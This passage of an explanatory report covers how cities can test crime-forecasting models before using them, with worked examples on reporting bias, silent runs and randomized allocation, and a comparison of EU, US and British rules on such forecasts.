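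The algorithm picked men with higher predicted risk, on average, than outreach workers did. But among men with the same predicted risk, those picked by the workers were later involved in more gun violence. The workers apparently knew about dangers that did not appear in police records, perhaps a recent dispute.

Staff also considered who was likely to benefit. They were told to recommend the men at highest risk, but often reported passing over men who did not seem ready to change or who faced too many obstacles to taking part. In the terms used by Heller and colleagues, they were trying to judge the treatment effect as well as Y(0), the outcome without treatment. About 78% of the men they referred started the programme, compared with 37% of those referred by the algorithm, according to NBER's *Combating Gun Violence with Job Opportunities and Therapy*.

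Among the men outreach workers recommended, violence fell only for those who also had high predicted risk. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that combining workers' judgement with an algorithm may select men better than using either alone, though they describe this analysis as exploratory. The lottery randomized who received an offer but not who made the referral, so the men from each source differed in many ways. A city would need a new trial to find out whether having outreach workers choose from among men with high scores works better than the workers' usual method.

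## What an evaluation before use has to show, and what the rules require

A city that wants to combine a forecast with its staff's judgement must decide how much evidence to collect before the scores affect anyone. The argument for testing first is that the scores shift scarce resources, their errors affect identifiable people and places, and acting on the scores changes the data needed to detect those errors.

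Patrols and mentoring places are limited, so giving one to an area or a person means another goes without. Semsar and colleagues point out that even if a model ranked every area the same, a force with ten patrols would have to leave the other areas without one. Many forecast errors persist. In the Bogotá simulation, the model kept missing the same low-reporting districts, and the Chicago list of 4,244 people included only one woman. Random errors would matter less, because each street would lose on some days and gain on others. Once patrols begin, a low burglary count in a flagged square could mean that the patrols worked or that the forecast was too high.

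Acting on the scores spoils the data much faster in some cases than in others. In Los Angeles, most officers' visits to PredPol's boxes were too brief to change the records much. A city can also detect errors later if it keeps some patrols or places independent of the scores. Some tests may therefore be able to wait until after launch, but a city must first collect whatever it can't recover afterwards, above all a record of how its present method performs. How much more it tests before launch should depend on the stakes, so a map that guides a leaflet drop needs less testing than a list that sends police to people's homes.

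### Biased data, delay and human judgement

Critics of police data say that a test on past records only compares one biased dataset with another. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a report for the Council of Europe, gives an example from the 1980s. A British medical school used its staff's earlier decisions to train a program to sort applications, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff apparently had. The program would probably have scored well if it had been tested against more decisions by the same staff.

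The objection is right about what passing the test means, but failing it is still informative. If a model predicts police records no better than last year's counts do, there is little reason to expect it to outperform those counts on unrecorded crimes. A model designed to correct for missing reports is an exception, but it needs evidence from outside the records anyway.

Another objection is that delay harms people. Heller and colleagues argue that ignoring predictions of who will be shot is itself harmful. But waiting leads to fewer extra injuries than the total a programme guided by the model could prevent, because a city that waits still gives its places to people whom staff select, and some of them would also have been shot.

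Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme whose participants are chosen by staff prevents three shootings a year. If a model chose them instead, the programme would have a 70% chance of preventing six a year and a 30% chance of preventing one, perhaps because of a hidden coding error. Using the model at once would therefore prevent an average of 4.5 shootings a year, or 22.5 over five years. The city could instead spend the first year dividing the places at random between the model's choices and the staff's, then keep the better method. This would prevent an average of 3.75 shootings in the first year and 5.1 in each later year (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3), or about 24.2 over the five years.

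Compared with acting at once, testing first prevents 0.75 fewer shootings in the first year and 0.6 more in every later one. This assumes that one year is enough to show whether the model works and that without a test the city would never notice a bad model. If the city were already 95% sure that the model worked, acting at once would be better, preventing 28.8 shootings rather than 27.8. But a city should be slow to claim that much certainty, because the West Midlands team described its Most Serious Violence model as nearly ready for use four months before reporting the coding error.

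The third objection is that the existing method may be worse. Heller and colleagues note that violence prevention services often rely on the staff of community organisations to find participants. These workers know about risks that police data miss, but they can overlook people they have never met, and their organisations have reason to choose people who are easy to find and cheap to serve. Ordinary hot spots policing, the existing method for patrols, can also create feedback loops.

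So a city can't assume that its present method is safe or that a model would be better. Police officers in England predicted repeat domestic abuse poorly, but the men whom outreach workers in Chicago picked for the READI programme did better in it than those the algorithm picked. To find out which method works better, a city has to compare them, and for that it needs to know what its staff do now. It could start collecting this information at little cost by recording for a few months whom staff select, whom they turn down and why.

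### A sequence of tests

The table lists the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so a city can reject a weak model before it affects anyone. The pass conditions are judgements based on how earlier models failed, not official standards.

| Step | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Define the decision and its capacity | The city can state who will act on the scores, what they will do, and how many people or places they can reach |
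| Choose a well-measured outcome | A source independent of the police gives similar counts, overall and for each main group or area |
| Compare with current practice and a simple baseline | At the real capacity, the model finds more cases than either, over several periods and by more than chance |
| Check errors by group and area | Predicted and actual numbers agree within each, and any remaining error is not in the more harmful direction |
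| Test sensitivity to unequal reporting | The choice of people or places holds across the plausible range of reporting rates |
| Run the model without acting on it | Accuracy on live records falls within the range that the test on past data gave |
| Hold a trial | Acting on the scores improves outcomes more than current practice does |
| Monitor, with some allocation independent of the score | The independent part keeps confirming the forecasts, and a named person can stop the system |

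Chicago's first list of people at risk would have failed this evaluation at the start, because commanders received names without a clear way to protect anyone. READI defined the decision much better. According to Heller and colleagues, community organisations received publicly available information about the men the algorithm identified and invited the men to take part voluntarily. Nobody shared information about them with law enforcement. The organisers had also consulted residents of the affected communities. Even an offer of help needs care, because it can stigmatise or endanger someone if others learn the reason for it.

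For some harms, no police record measures the outcome well. NCVPP's *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), from a national policing centre for England and Wales, estimates that at least one in five recorded crimes involves the threats it covers, which include domestic abuse. It adds that recorded crime is incomplete because many victims never report. A council deciding where to place domestic abuse services should therefore check any model trained on police records against helpline, hospital or survey data.

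Differences in error between groups need a separate test because good overall accuracy does not rule them out. In the Baltimore simulations, settings with smaller gaps between individual neighbourhoods tended to have higher accuracy, but Semsar and colleagues found no such link for the gap between Black and White neighbourhoods. The more harmful error is usually a forecast that is too high when it guides patrols, and one that is too low when it guides services. If a group has too few people to test, as with White men near the top of the Chicago ranking, evaluators should report that instead of a pass.

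### When unequal recording reverses a ranking

Suppose police recorded 120 crimes in area A and 100 in area B, and a city can fund a service in only one of them. Let a and b be the recording rates, the shares of crimes in each area that enter police data. The true numbers are 120/a and 100/b, so B has more crime than A when

b/a < 100/120 = 0.83.

The ranking reverses if B's recording rate is below 83% of A's. For example, if police data include 60% of crimes in A, the rate in B would have to be below 50%. The analyst can't work out either rate from police records alone, but only needs to find out whether the ratio could plausibly be that low.

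A victim survey can provide this evidence. The three results in the table are invented and assume that police record every crime victims report. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Victims surveyed in each area | Reporting rate in A | Reporting rate in B | B's rate as a share of A's | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 42% | 84% to 103% | A has more crime |
| 100 | 45% | 42% | 68% to 128% | The survey can't tell |
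| 400 | 45% | 30% | 55% to 80% | B has more crime |

The top two rows have the same reporting rates, but only the larger survey is large enough to answer the question. If a tenth of residents had been victims, finding 1,000 victims in one area would take about 10,000 interviews. The survey used for the Bogotá simulation included about that many for the whole city. Surveys of this size are feasible for a few large districts, especially if the analyst pools several years of data, but not for city blocks.

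The analyst also has to check whether police record the crimes reported to them. Inspectors found that Hertfordshire police recorded 75.7% of reported violent crimes and Essex police 96.2%. If A were in Essex, B were in Hertfordshire and their residents were equally likely to report violence, then at these rates 120 recorded crimes in A would correspond to about 125 reported ones, and 100 in B to about 132, which would reverse the ranking.

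Differences in reporting are much less likely to reverse the ranking of two areas when the gap in recorded crime is large. If A had 300 recorded crimes and B had 100, B would have more actual crime only if its reporting rate were less than a third of A's. Even in Bogotá, the lowest district reporting rate was 39% of the highest. The analyst should therefore concentrate on places near the cut-off, where small differences in reporting decide who gets the service. Chance also matters there, since two areas with the same underlying risk could record 120 and 100 crimes in one year.

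If the evidence can't show whether area A or area B ranks higher, the city should treat them as tied. It could split the service between them, alternate between them or draw lots, and drawing lots would also start a randomized trial.

A city that divides its resources in proportion to the forecast needs accurate shares as well as a stable ranking. If residents report 45% of crimes in A and 40% in B, A still has more crime, about 267 incidents to B's 250. But A would get 54.5% of the resources for 51.6% of the crime. The city has to decide how large an error in the shares it will accept.

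### Running the model without acting on it

In a silent run, the model scores live records while staff work as before. The analyst dates and saves each set of scores, keeps it from anyone who could act on it, and later compares it with what happened. Ideally, someone other than the developer makes the comparison.

A silent run catches problems that a test on past data can miss, such as records that arrive late, a broken data feed or a coding error like the one in the West Midlands. It does not reveal crimes the police never learn about, because its outcomes usually come from the same police records.

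Based on the test on past data, a live run in Chicago should find roughly 67 to 100 victims among the top 500 people, and a much lower number would be a reason to stop. The full count would take 18 months, but serious errors can appear sooner. The West Midlands model's forecasts were supposed to prove correct within two years for 54% of the people it flagged. If their risk were steady, 100 flagged people would commit about seven of the predicted offences in the first three months. Leaving aside delays in charging, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 850.

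A city worried about delay could therefore schedule an early review for gross errors and a later one for accuracy, and prepare the trial in the meantime. During the silent run, people with high scores should still receive any help they would have received without the model.

### Keeping some allocation independent

If the model passes the silent run, the city can begin a trial that assigns places in the programme by lottery. When there are more eligible people than places, a lottery need not reduce the number who get help. As the earlier trials showed, the trial needs enough events to detect an effect, and the city should measure the outcome by a method that the programme does not affect.

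After the trial, the city can keep using the lottery for a few squares. It can send a few patrols to randomly chosen squares outside the list to check whether the forecast misses dangerous places, and withhold extra patrols from a few randomly chosen listed squares to check whether they would still be dangerous without the extra patrols.

Suppose a force randomly chooses two of its 20 listed squares each day to leave without extra patrols. Over a year, that gives 730 daily crime counts, each for one square. At the crime rate in the Southwest division of Los Angeles on days when officers did not have the software's map, these counts would total about 14 crimes. If the true rate had halved, the force would expect about seven. If it recorded seven or fewer, it would have good reason to re-examine its list, because a total that low would occur only about 3% of the time at the old rate. The numbers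 are too small to measure a modest benefit from the patrols, so monitoring can't replace the trial.

For a service, the equivalent is to reserve some places for people the model did not choose, including those with no score. Outreach workers or hospitals could refer them. The city would keep learning about needs that don't appear in police data, and people without police records would still have a way into the programme. The city should also set an expiry date for every score, so that staff can't act on out-of-date forecasts as officers in Chicago could.

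### The Home Office's review of police demand

A city may still need a lot of evidence after researchers have found many predictors, as an official British review illustrates. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026), published on 16 July to support decisions about policing, looked for factors associated with the crimes and other incidents that police have to deal with. The reviewers found 928 papers and included 62, which contained 1,114 analyses linking 49 predictors to 27 types of demand.

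Higher levels of deprivation, education and income inequality were associated with more burglary, robbery and theft, and higher unemployment with more violent crime. Changes in the size, density and turnover of the population were generally associated with more crime. The review also covers road accidents, which increased with traffic volume and the number of junctions.

Police demand is a well-measured outcome for a force deciding how many call handlers it needs. An unreported burglary produces no call, so leaving it out is correct. Police demand would be the wrong outcome for a victim-support service, which also needs to reach people who don't call the police. Predictors that suit shift planning could therefore be misleading for allocating help.

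The Home Office states that the review establishes relationships, not causes. For example, a larger prison population was associated with less crime, but this does not show what would happen if courts sent more people to prison. A predictor can also be associated with recorded crime because it affects whether crimes are reported. The review rated evidence by quantity, so the evidence for a predictor was "good" if there were at least seven analyses, even if they disagreed. Of the 49 predictors, 18 reached that level. If none of the 1,114 relationships were real, about 56 would still be expected to appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

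An association between a factor and crime also doesn't show that the factor helps forecast crime. Heller and colleagues note that many studies of gun violence find risk factors within one dataset without checking whether they predict later events. The Home Office's list is a useful source of features for a model, but a police force would still have to test whether adding deprivation or unemployment makes forecasts more accurate than using last year's counts alone.

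### The EU's rules on person forecasts

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act bans some crime forecasts about individuals and sets testing duties for others. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling or assessing personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The reason given in the European Commission's *Recital 42* is that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for the ban as high, because a system must meet several conditions to be prohibited.

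The meaning of "solely" is open to dispute. In the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples, a system that scores young suspects in detention for their risk of reoffending is high-risk but lawful, because facts already link the suspects to a crime. The examples are less helpful for a list like Chicago's, which scored hundreds of thousands of people with old arrests. The Commission notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

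Forecasts of who will become a victim of crime are also high-risk when used by police or on their behalf. A charity that scores people for its own mentoring scheme may fall outside this category, although the Act separately lists some decisions about public services.

Developers of high-risk systems must test them before use, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and state their accuracy in the instructions. They must also look for harmful bias in the data and correct it. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for crime forecasts. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. The duties cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

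The technical standards that would give developers detailed methods are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

### Place forecasts under the EU's rules

Most place forecasts fall outside the high-risk list. In its examples, the European Commission excludes systems that predict burglary risk in a neighbourhood and crime maps that give neighbourhoods "criminality scores", as long as they do not profile individuals. The list would include a system that predicts whether a specific person will commit a crime in the area.

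This creates a gap in the Act's rules on feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, but this duty does not cover ordinary place forecasts such as PredPol's, the subject of most research on these loops. For crime forecasting, this gap is a more basic problem than the legal shortcomings that *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies in the article containing the duty.

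The European Union's 2026 amendments make it easier to test place forecasts voluntarily. The legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias now also covers developers and users of systems that are not high-risk, if the processing is strictly necessary and they follow the safeguards. An analyst can use this data to check a model's errors by group even if the model does not use it.

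### American and British rules

In the United States, the main federal guidance is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Federal agencies must test high-impact AI under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment before using it, then monitor it in use. Law-enforcement uses such as scoring individuals and forecasting crime are presumed to be high-impact, so the memorandum can cover forecasts of where crime will happen. An agency can rebut the presumption if the output is not a main basis for decisions with significant effects, and senior officials can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind city or state police, who have been the country's main users of crime forecasts.

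Constitutional limits do apply to local police. Heller and colleagues point out that a prediction alone may not provide the "reasonable suspicion" needed for a traffic stop, especially if police can raise a person's score through their own actions. The reasonable-suspicion standard limits what officers can do with a forecast, but it does not require anyone to test the forecast.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including police forces and councils, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. This duty applies to forecasts about places as well as people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A force that buys a crime forecast should therefore not rely on the supplier's assurances. Police chiefs also agreed a covenant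 on AI in 2023, with principles such as transparency and accountability, but it is guidance and sets no minimum accuracy.

| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | British equality duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users | Federal agencies | Public bodies |
| Person forecasts | Some banned, many others high-risk | Presumed high-impact | Covered |
| Place forecasts | Usually outside the high-risk list | Presumed high-impact | Covered |
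| Accuracy test before use | Required for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Required for high-impact systems | No specific test |
| Bias test before use | Required for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Impact assessment, with no set bias test | Police must take reasonable steps to check |

Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that most equality laws protect people only on specific grounds, such as skin colour, and may miss unfair differences between groups not defined by those grounds. In a city like Bogotá, where residents of some rich and some poor districts seldom call the police, a forecast could underestimate crime in both without clearly disadvantaging any group that the law protects.

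None of the three sets of rules specifically requires a police force to compare its forecast with last year's crime counts, calculate whether unequal reporting would reverse the ranking, or run a trial of the forecast. A force or council that wants this evidence has to ask for it before signing a contract, along with access to the scores, the right to publish the results, and records of what staff did in response.
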